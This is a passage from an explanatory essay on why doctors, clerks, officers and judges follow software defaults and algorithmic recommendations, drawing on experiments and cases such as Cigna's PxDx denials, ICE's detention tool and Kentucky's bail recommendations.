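One or two clicks take little effort compared with a medical decision. Unticking a telemetry order takes about a second, yet changing that default moved orders by 58 percentage points. The 15-keystroke difference in New York moved prescribing by perhaps 7 to 11 points. The decisions were different, but if people were mainly avoiding keystrokes, we would expect the larger difference in effort to have the larger effect.

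It is more plausible that many doctors never worked out whether the patient needed telemetry than that the effort of a click fully explains their choices. If the click were the whole explanation, the override rule would imply that more than half of their decisions about telemetry depended on a benefit worth about a second of their time.

Some doctors may be nearly indifferent about a routine test, and a click can feel like more of an effort at the end of a long list of orders. Still, the argument is convincing evidence that physical effort is not the main cause of such large effects. It is less convincing as evidence that people are avoiding thought, because a default that takes one click to change would also have a large effect if doctors took the tick as advice.

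Ortmann and colleagues tested cognitive effort more directly by varying the time available for thinking. They asked 202 students in Sydney to decide 12 times how many of four possible losses to insure against. The screen started with either no insurance or full insurance, and students could add or remove cover by clicking.

Students who worked at their own pace insured an average of 2.07 losses when the screen started with no insurance and 2.57 when it started with full insurance. They spent about 16 seconds on each choice. Other students had to stay on each screen for 45 seconds. They insured an average of 2.33 losses when the screen started with no insurance and 2.26 when it started with full insurance, and the difference was not significant.

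With the fixed wait, neither thinking nor clicking delayed the next screen. Changing the default took at most four clicks, so the result is more likely due to thinking than to clicking. The timer did not change who had set the default or where the screen started, but students who thought for longer may have paid less attention to both. The experiment therefore supports cognitive effort as an explanation but does not rule out the other channels.

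The published version, *Defaults and cognitive effort* (2023), adds that students who spent longer on a choice were more likely to change the default. This is weaker evidence than the timer, because changing the default itself takes time.

### Too little time to decide

In White's experiments, some people had only two seconds to decide whether to donate a 10-cent bonus to charity. In the pooled results, 78% of these people donated when donation was the default, compared with 33% when it was not. Among people given more time, the figures were 61% and 51%. Time pressure widened the gap from 10 points to 45.

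Two seconds is an extreme limit, and some people may have failed to click before the page moved on. In the largest experiment, the default had a bigger effect on people who did not know about the limit (65 points) than on those who did (46 points). White suggests that people who knew about the limit tried to correct for its influence. A simpler explanation is that they hurried, although participants with the short limit did not report feeling less able to decide.

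White also cites several studies in which effort seemed not to matter. Default effects were similar for people who took about 20 seconds to choose a light bulb and for people who took about a minute. In a study of hotel amenities, a recommendation to spend at least a minute deciding made no difference, but participants took about five minutes either way. In another experiment, increasing cognitive load, the demand on people's mental capacity, did not change how often they kept the default. That last result is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on cognitive effort, which should have mattered more when people had less capacity to spare.

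An experiment by the economist Steffen Altmann and coauthors found that people with scarce mental resources were more likely to stay passive. Encouraging active choice reduced passivity and improved the targeted decisions, but worsened results in other tasks. A hospital that replaces a default with a compulsory question may likewise take up attention that its doctors need for other work.

People may also avoid thinking for reasons other than effort. Momsen and Schneider (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias*, asked about 2,300 people to choose between two charity donations worth $100. The default had a much larger effect when participants could avoid information about the options, and participants with a default also gave less weight to new information. Some may have wanted to save effort, while others may have wanted to avoid learning something that would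 make them uncomfortable keeping the default.

Effort alone does not explain the laboratory results. Extra time removed the default effect in the insurance experiment, but a 10-point gap remained in White's pooled results even with extra time. These experiments all involved small stakes or unfamiliar choices, whereas a doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients may think of an alternative with little effort.

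### Insurance denials signed in batches

Caseloads can be far heavier in professional work than in any of these experiments. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular diagnoses. According to former employees, software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

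Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The denials took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours.

Denial was the default, and a doctor could accept 50 denials with one submission but would have had to open a file to check even one. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled. Alan Muney, the former executive who helped create the system, said that requiring a manual review of every denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

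Cigna's handling of one nerve test shows that when reviewing claims is expensive, the default a company chooses can decide whether they are paid. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. It then added the test to the PxDx list, which made denial the default for some diagnoses. Cigna expected the change to produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year.

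Patients then had to make an effort of their own to reverse a denial. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the PxDx denial of his claim for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna had deemed unnecessary. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop patients from receiving care. According to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, Cigna later said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

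If the documents are accurate, the average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors did not consider each claim separately. It does not show that they would have disagreed with the denials after reading the files. They may have trusted the list, and the company's procedures seem to have given them little reason or opportunity to check it.

Members of Cigna's health plans sued the company in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed several claims but allowed some plaintiffs to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025)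 describes their argument that the plans promised a medical director would review whether care was necessary, and that Cigna broke that promise by using PxDx.

Cigna had replied that its doctors make the decisions, because they are the ones who use the system. Courthouse News reports that the judge rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge let the claim go forward but did not decide whether the plaintiffs' account of PxDx was true. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

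The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026. The plaintiffs want to represent other members too, and argue in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna applied the same process to everyone. In the *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, both sides asked the court to make 29 October the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on that question. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

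### Job-centre clerks in Poland

Polish job centres, which did not use batch signing, began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but they questioned fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's decisions, according to a 2019 AlgorithmWatch article by Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher who studied the system.

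Niklas gave three reasons for the low rate of changes: clerks lacked time to consider the details, feared repercussions from supervisors, and believed that the process was objective. Lack of time increases the mental effort of an override, and fear of a supervisor discourages overrides much as procedural hurdles do. Belief in the system's objectivity is closer to trust in its accuracy. No one can tell from this rate how much each reason contributed. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the profiling rules lacked a proper basis in legislation, and the government abolished the system in 2019.

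## Implied endorsement: the default read as advice

A surgeon may leave a default in place because changing it takes effort, even when the surgeon thinks it is wrong. Implied endorsement changes what the surgeon thinks of the default, because a number already in the box looks like one that somebody had a reason to choose.

### Why following a default can be reasonable

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, argue that default effects arise partly because people who set defaults tend to choose the option they favour, and people who encounter a default can infer this. In one of their experiments, participants playing policymakers were more likely to make organ donation the default if they were willing to be donors themselves and thought others should be. Participants who learned which default a policymaker had chosen inferred that a policymaker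 who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

A default can be evidence of what somebody recommends, and a person without a strong view may do well to follow it. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that people who choose differently when only the default has changed can be rational, even though their choices look inconsistent, if they learned something relevant from the default.

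How far a default should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it would be if it were the better option:

*odds that the default is better, after seeing it* = *odds before* × (chance of this default if it is better / chance of this default if it is worse)

In the hernia example, the surgeon put the chance that 12 was better at 75% before seeing the screen and 65% afterwards. The odds in favour of 30 rose from 0.33 (25/75) to 0.54 (35/65), so the surgeon treated a default of 30 as about 1.6 times as likely if 30 was the better quantity than if 12 was. If the surgeon knew that a careful committee had chosen the number and was right 80% of the time, this ratio would be 4 (80/20), and the chance that 30 was better would rise to 57%. If the 30 were only the manufacturer's pack size, the ratio would be 1, and the surgeon should ignore the default.

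The argument fails if people don't set defaults to favour what they want. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes experiments in which Margaret Neale and three colleagues found that people trying to influence others often don't use defaults to do it, a pattern they called "default neglect". If hospital staff are equally careless about defaults, the ratio is close to 1, and doctors who see a recommendation in every pre-filled box are reading too much into it. A committee that debates a dose is probably more deliberate than a participant in an experiment, but many defaults are set without a committee.

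People can also infer an opinion from an empty box. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, added a version in which the policymaker set no default, and participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. Participants also saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. By analogy, doctors may be more likely to read a ticked box as a recommendation than an unticked box as a warning.

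### Honest and selfish defaults in a card game

Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, tested how people respond to a default setter's motives. Their 288 participants, mostly students in Bonn, played in pairs for 50 rounds. In each round, one player saw two or five cards from a set of nine and had to say whether the set held more red or black cards. The other player, the default setter, received a message about the majority colour that was right 80% of the time, and then chose "red" or "black" as the default. Rejecting the default took one extra screen and there was no time limit, so effort mattered little.

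The player who made the decision always earned points for a correct answer. In one version of the game, the default setter did too. In another, the setter earned points whenever the answer was "red", correct or not. In a mixed version, half the setters had each incentive, and their partners did not know which one their setter had.

| Default setter earns points for | Defaults that matched the setter's information | Defaults accepted |
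|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 98% | 90% |
| Either, depending on the setter | 75% | 74% |
| The answer "red" | 56% | 58% |

Even a player who ignored the default would choose it about half the time, because it would often match the cards the player had seen. The 58% therefore suggests that selfish defaults had little influence.

Players also weighed their own evidence. Suppose a player sees three black cards and two red ones, which makes a black majority 69% likely, and an honest partner sets "red" as the default. The formula gives odds of 1.8 to 1 for red (31/69 × 4), so the player should follow the default. With four black cards and one red, a black majority is 94% likely at first and still about 80% likely after the default. Players with such strong evidence almost always rejected a default that contradicted it. Players with middling evidence made more mistakes when the setter was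 selfish, because they followed the default somewhat too often, and they earned less as a result.

The experiment helps to distinguish trust in an institution from trust in a tool's accuracy. Altmann and colleagues write the setter's payoff as

*setter's payoff* = *μ* × *user's payoff* + *setter's private interest*

where a larger *μ* means that the setter cares more about the user. Trust in the institution is the belief that *μ* is large compared with the private interest. Trust in accuracy is a belief about how often the setter's information is right, and in this game everyone knew that the figure was 80%. Acceptance fell from 90% to 58% although the setters' information was equally good throughout, so the players were responding to motives.

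A second experiment compared defaults with plain advice. Its registered plan, *Defaults vs. Direct Advice* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2018), proposed to have 576 people play a similar game in which the first player either set a default or sent a message. *Communicating through Defaults* (2025) reports that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice, so the information in a default does not explain its whole effect. The rest could come from effort, reference dependence, or people wrongly treating a default as a stronger signal than a message.

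### Surgeons who did not notice the change

Endorsement seems to require that people see the default and think about who set it, but users may do neither. After the University of Michigan cut its default for tonsillectomy patients from 30 opioid doses to 12, prescriptions for exactly 12 became far more common. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, then interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons, 11 of whom were residents. None had noticed the change. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of those ten wrongly believed the new default had not affected how much they prescribed.

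When the interviewer asked about defaults, some surgeons described them as an implied endorsement of the quantity shown. A resident said that surgeons take the default to be the right amount for the operation, adding, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic", the hospital's record software. Another assumed that the people who built the order set had worked hard on it and used data. Others described the effort of changing a default. One resident said that surgeons hurry between cases and are "not gonna override things". Another said that the default saves surgeons from working out a quantity or asking the senior surgeon, which could reflect either trust in the default or a wish to save effort.

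The surgeons did not notice that the default had changed from 30 to 12, but they may still have seen the 12 and read it as advice. Residents spend only three months at a time on the service, and not everyone Chua and colleagues interviewed had used both versions of the order set. A resident who had only ever seen 12 could take it for the standard amount without knowing that the default had recently been 30.

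A surgeon who did not look at the quantity cannot have taken it as advice about the quantity. But the surgeon may not have looked because they trusted whoever built the order set, much as people sign a form that a reliable colleague has filled in. In that case, endorsement and saved effort together explain why the quantity stayed at 12, and it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

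In both cases, the surgeon trusts order sets in general, and so trusts any number that appears in one. A year earlier, the surgeon would have trusted 30 just as much. This limits endorsement as a guide to good prescribing, because a surgeon who trusts both numbers equally has learned nothing about which is better.

The interviews can't show how common each explanation was. They took place in October 2021, at least two months after the prescriptions in question, and the interviewer had led the original study. Surgeons who were wrong about whether the default affected them may also be wrong about how it did.

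Some surgeons wanted to know where the default of 12 came from. One senior surgeon wondered whether it had been chosen by "an IT person in Wisconsin", Epic's home state, or by a colleague who wanted to change other people's practice without their knowledge. Many surgeons became more supportive when they learned that the number was based on how many doses earlier patients had used. They were asking who set the default and why. Few could have been judging its accuracy for a particular patient, since it was 12 for everyone.

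Another senior surgeon said that defaults could signal the right amount to busy residents, "although not for me". Chua and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which surgical residents were the least likely to depart from a new default. This matches the card game, where people with less information of their own relied more on the default. But residents may also have less time, so the effort of changing the default could also explain the pattern.

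### Recommendations and flags

A preset quantity in an order set is only an implied recommendation, whereas AI tools can state their advice outright. Several experiments have varied how directly they do so. Participants saw the advice and then chose with no option already entered, so the results reflect the influence of the advice without the effort of changing a default.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. Some participants saw a language model's recommendation ("you should call for police help"), while others saw only a flag for risk of violence. The instructions were to call the police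 only if the man might turn violent, so the flag and the recommendation pointed to the same action.

The researchers also trained one version of the model to be biased, so that it suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. They measured the model's influence with odds ratios, which give the factor by which its suggestion multiplied the odds of calling the police:

| Participants | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
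|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

For example, if 30% of clinicians would have called the police anyway, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises that to 54%, and 1.57 raises it to 40%. Flags therefore had less influence than recommendations, and clinicians seem to have ignored the biased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians thought the model raised flags unreasonably often.

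Clinicians without AI advice showed no detectable bias. Among those given biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among those given biased flags, neither difference was detectable. The evidence that wording changed how far clinicians followed the biased model is strong, because the confidence intervals do not overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations, 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). The evidence that wording changed their racial bias is weaker, because the intervals for that bias do overlap.

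One explanation is that "you should" endorses an action, while a flag leaves the participant to decide what the risk justifies. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that any system that recommends an action must presuppose value judgements, such as how much risk to a patient is acceptable. A descriptive system leaves more of these judgements to the user, though the choice of what to describe isn't neutral either. Participants may also have taken a recommendation as a sign that the model's confidence was high, and so trusted it to be more accurate. The experiment did not measure either belief.

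### Doctors who adapted the advice

Less directive advice did not help in a more recent experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treating it have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool that places the possible plans on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other.

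In the records of 6,928 patients, the tool's choices were associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' choices. This advantage shrank significantly for complex patients, whether they had abnormal results in many organ systems or plausible treatments that differed widely. A doctor who rightly trusts the tool in general could therefore be wrong to trust it in a complex case.

The experiment used six hard cases. Each of 228 American critical care physicians made decisions on four to six of them, one without AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

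A single recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched the AI's plan from 8.0% to 26.8%. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. We would expect this if doctors gave some weight to the recommendation simply because the tool had made it.

If doctors had always followed the single recommendation, only 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI. Their actual rate was 56.3%, because many of them improved on poor advice. A doctor might, for example, accept the tool's advice on fluids but change the vasopressors. With poor advice, the share who chose a plan one step away from the recommended one on the grid rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, while with good advice it fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

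When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than distant ones. This is partly because the poor recommendations in these cases tended to be close to a good plan. If the recommendations had been badly wrong, a small adjustment would not have been enough.

Doctors did worse with the other two formats, making optimal decisions 47.9% of the time with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. When the list of options to avoid was poor, the share of doctors who chose a plan on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so the warnings deterred them from choosing good treatments. Among the three formats, only the single recommendation and the options to avoid differed significantly from each other, and none differed significantly from having no AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how doctors use advice than about whether this tool would help them.

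The number of available choices may help explain why directive advice did harm in Adam's experiment but not here. A participant who half agrees with a recommendation to call the police must accept or reject it, but a doctor choosing among more than a dozen plans can pick one that partly follows the tool's recommendation. Studies that record only whether the doctor followed the advice would count these adapted plans as overrides.

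Seven physicians, five of whom had seen a single recommendation, wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This feeling is closer to accountability than to endorsement, and it could improve a decision even if the doctor had a low opinion of the tool.

### Recommendations in emergencies

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared information with recommendations more directly. They asked 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries to watch 12 simulated cases under time pressure and decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no AI support in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's condition in others, and a summary with a risk estimate and a recommendation in the rest. The researchers scripted the AI's output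 and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support (interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone had no significant effect, with an odds ratio of 1.26. But the difference between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the study doesn't establish that the recommendation caused the improvement.

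The timing of the recommendations adds to the doubt. They appeared only at the end of each case, and for about a third of the decisions (134 of 408), the clinician had already moved on. Answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in this condition and 55% with the summary alone, although the displays were the same up to that point. Part of the gap may be because clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer no longer counted in this group, and some of it may be chance.

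The clinicians' comments show that they can see a tool's advice as endorsed without trusting its accuracy. A surgical resident said they might be afraid to go against the tool because "I assume the AI was trained on the best standard", yet had "no idea how accurate it is". A senior surgeon asked whose recommendations the AI was using, and said that knowing how colleagues were trained was a reason to trust them. Others worried that rejecting the advice could make their team distrust them or have legal consequences. These clinicians might follow the advice without believing that anyone competent had endorsed it.

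### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Whoever controls a recommendation can use its authority to change what people do. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to score each person it arrests for flight risk and danger to the public. Until June 2017, the software could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option to recommend release and made referrals much rarer, so the software recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

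Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have assessed differently, but officers became only slightly more likely to reject that recommendation. Supervisors also overruled officers' release decisions more often than before.

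The fall has more than one possible cause. ICE changed how the tool calculated flight risk at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. Some officers had also begun to reject release recommendations in February 2017, before the software changed. The fall in June was sudden, which suggests that the software mattered, but the software change may have formalised a policy that officers were already adopting.

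Before the change, the officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that this may be because they answer to supervisors and so lack independence. An officer in that position may take the recommendation as a sign of what the agency wants and follow it without believing that the person is dangerous. Judges have more independence, but Hausman notes that Albright's study of bail decisions also found large responses to changed recommendations.

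Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain access to ICE's algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations, although ICE presented them as assessments of risk. If they are right, an officer who read "detain" as a finding about one person mistook an enforcement policy for a prediction.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion supplied medical record software to U.S. doctors. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer. In return for nearly $1 million, it built an alert that both companies expected would increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. The money came from the manufacturer's marketing department, which also helped design the alert.

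The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and gave them a list of possible treatments. In its criminal charge, the Department of Justice alleged that the list included opioids "without regard to the medical appropriateness of each option". Doctors still had to choose a treatment, so the alert was advice rather than a default.

Players in the card game knew how the default setter earned points, so they discounted defaults that served the setter. A doctor who thought the software was neutral had no reason to do the same. An opioid on the list would look to that doctor like a clinical suggestion, even though it was there because a manufacturer had paid for it.

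It is unclear how many prescriptions the alert caused. RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* reports that the alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, and that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But a pain alert may appear most often to doctors who treat a lot of pain, and those doctors would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway.

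Practice Fusion paid $145 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases. The civil settlement also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored to increase sales, though no court ruled on those claims. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Practice Fusion had to publish documents about the scheme and have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

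## Reference dependence: the recommendation as the point from which departures are judged

Some people might keep a default even if changing it took no effort and they knew a computer had picked it at random, because moving away from a starting point can feel like giving something up.

*Status quo bias* is a pattern of behaviour in which people choose an option more often when it is already in place. One possible cause is *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

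The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term status quo bias in 1988. They gave people different versions of the same hypothetical decisions. In one decision, participants had inherited a large sum and had to choose an investment. Some had inherited cash, and others a portfolio that already included one of the options. People chose an investment more often if they already held it. Other researchers later repeated four of the questions and found clear evidence of the bias in three, about budgets, investments and jobs, but not in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

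Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought status quo bias had other causes besides loss aversion. People may also keep their current option because switching takes effort or money, or because changing course would mean admitting that an earlier choice was wrong. So status quo bias is not in itself evidence of loss aversion.

A doctor with a new patient has no existing investment to hold on to. But if software recommends a treatment, the doctor may judge every other choice against what would have happened under the recommendation.

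### Why a mistake can weigh more after an override

Suppose an emergency doctor is deciding whether to admit a patient with chest pain. If the doctor sends the patient home and the patient gets worse, the harm is 10 points. Admission would have prevented that harm.

Suppose the doctor's reference point is the result of following the software's recommendation, and losses relative to that point count double. If the software recommended admission and the doctor sent the patient home instead, the result is 10 points worse than the reference point, and the doctor feels it as a loss of 20. If the software recommended sending the patient home and the doctor complied, the result is the reference point, so there is no loss. Admission would have been a 10-point gain, which counts only once.

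| Software recommends | Felt result of sending the patient home | Felt result of admitting the patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sending the patient home | 0 | +10 | 10 |

A doctor who is deciding whether to risk harm to a patient gives that harm twice as much weight when the software has recommended admission, even though the harm is the same whatever the software recommends.

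Unlike the fixed penalty in the override rule, this extra weight applies only if the override turns out badly, so it matters less as the doctor becomes more certain of being right.

### A model of decisions with a recommendation

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) turns this idea into a mathematical model. A professional chooses between a *safe* option, such as admitting the patient, and a *risky* one, such as sending the patient home. The outcome is *good* if the patient would be fine at home and *bad* if not.

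The professional and the algorithm both have the context, *X*, such as the patient's age and test results. The professional also has private information, *H*, such as how ill the patient looks. The algorithm has private information, *M*, such as patterns in the records of past patients. The professional sees the algorithm's recommendation, *R*, but not *M*. (Here *R* is the recommendation, not the penalty in the override rule.) Since the professional and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, they could do better together than alone.

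The algorithm's designer cares about two kinds of error. Choosing the safe option when the outcome would have been good carries a loss of *c_I*, and choosing the risky option when the outcome is bad carries a loss of *c_II*. The professional cares about these losses too, but feels an extra loss after overriding the recommendation and making an error. This extra loss is *Δ_I* for a needlessly safe choice and *Δ_II* for a risky choice that goes wrong. There is no extra loss if the override turns out well.

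Let *p* be the professional's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, given *X*, *H* and *R*. If the algorithm has recommended the safe option, the risky one has an expected cost of *p*(*c_II* + *Δ_II*), and the safe one has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c_I*. The professional takes the risky option if *p* is no higher than the point where these are equal:

*p^safe = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)*

If the algorithm has recommended the risky option, the threshold is

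*p^risky = (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)*

Without the extra costs, both thresholds would be *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*). A recommendation therefore improves the decision by informing the professional about *p*, but also makes it worse, from the designer's point of view, by moving the threshold in favour of the recommended option.

One of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples shows how large the second effect might be. Suppose the doctor and the software each give the patient a danger score between 0 and 1. All scores are equally likely, the two scores are independent, and the patient will get worse at home if they add up to 1 or more. The software recommends admission when its own score is above 0.5. Let a needless admission count as a loss of 1 point and a wrong discharge as a loss of 3. Let *Δ_II* also be 3, so that a wrong discharge feels twice as bad if the software had recommended admission.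 As in the original example, *Δ_I* is zero.

A doctor working alone would accept a risk of up to 25%, or 1/(1 + 3), and send home patients with a score of up to 0.25. When the software recommends admission, the doctor learns that its score is above 0.5, which doubles the chance that a patient the doctor scored low will get worse. A doctor who still accepts a 25% risk would therefore send home only patients with scores up to 0.125. But the extra cost lowers the acceptable risk to 14%, or 1/(1 + 3 + 3), and the cut-off to about 0.07.

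| Who decides | Cost per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 375 points |
| Doctor with recommendations, no extra cost | 188 points |
| Doctor with recommendations and the extra cost | 193 points |

The extra penalty leads the doctor to admit about 27 more patients per 1,000. About 5 of them would have got worse at home, so admitting them avoids a loss of 16 points, but the other 22 did not need admission, and admitting them loses 22 points.

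In this example, over-compliance wastes only a small part of the software's benefit. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none if the extra costs are high and the algorithm has much less information than the professional, who then discards good information to follow a weak recommendation. The distortion also tends to be larger in hard cases, where an error is likely whichever option the professional chooses.

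### Why withholding some recommendations can help

If professionals are too reluctant to override a safe recommendation, the designer can have the algorithm give that recommendation less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the best response under certain conditions, at least when the extra penalty for overriding is small. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the decision the algorithm would make on its own.

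Another remedy is to have the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. Suppose the software in the example recommends sending patients home when its score is in the lowest third, recommends admission when it is in the highest third, and otherwise shows "don't know". The loss per 1,000 patients falls from 193 points to 128. Most of that gain comes from the doctor being able to tell three levels of danger apart instead of two, which would also help a doctor without reference dependence (from 188 points to 125). Only about 3 points of the gain come from reducing the distortion that reference dependence causes.

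A second example isolates the distortion better because it involves withholding information, which could only hurt a professional who felt no extra penalty for erring against a recommendation. The professional sees a risk score and treats a score above 50% as a recommendation to play safe. The designer then hides the scores closest to 50%. A professional who feels the extra penalty would lose a little information about borderline cases but stop being too cautious in them. If the penalty is 1 point for every error, plus 1 more for a wrong risky choice against the implied recommendation, hiding scores between 45% and 55% affects a fifth of cases and removes about a third of the harm from over-compliance.

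This works only if professionals treat getting no recommendation as neutral. The experiments on policy defaults found that people can read an opinion into the absence of a default, and a doctor might take a missing score to mean that the patient is fine. The model also assumes that professionals understand the recommendations correctly, but real users may not.

McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the designer and the professional agree on the ordinary costs of errors. If they disagree, recommendation dependence can serve the designer by pulling decisions towards the designer's priorities. Kentucky's legislature was in this position in 2011, when it wanted judges to rely less on money bail.

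### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

A defendant given money bail has to post money to leave jail before trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer typically described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

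The officer also filled in a checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges did not hear the points, but the officer could tell them the risk level, which was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The checklist stayed the same, unlike the scoring in ICE's immigration tool.

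The legislature was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A recommendation that matched their existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14.

Judges could already learn the risk level, so this recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations mattered only because they conveyed predictions. Albright tested this in two ways.

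The first method, difference-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group:

*effect* = change for low- and moderate-risk defendants − change for high-risk defendants

By this measure, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. The two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

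The second method compares defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the defendant with 13 gets the recommendation. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14. Part of this gap arose because defendants with 13 points also had a milder risk label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

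The law also made it mandatory, rather than optional, for judges to consider the predicted risk level. If some judges had ignored it before, part of the recommendation's apparent effect came from the prediction.

Albright estimated how often judges had ignored the risk label before the law by using the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that cut-off changed the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges responded as strongly in both periods when they used the label, they had used it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

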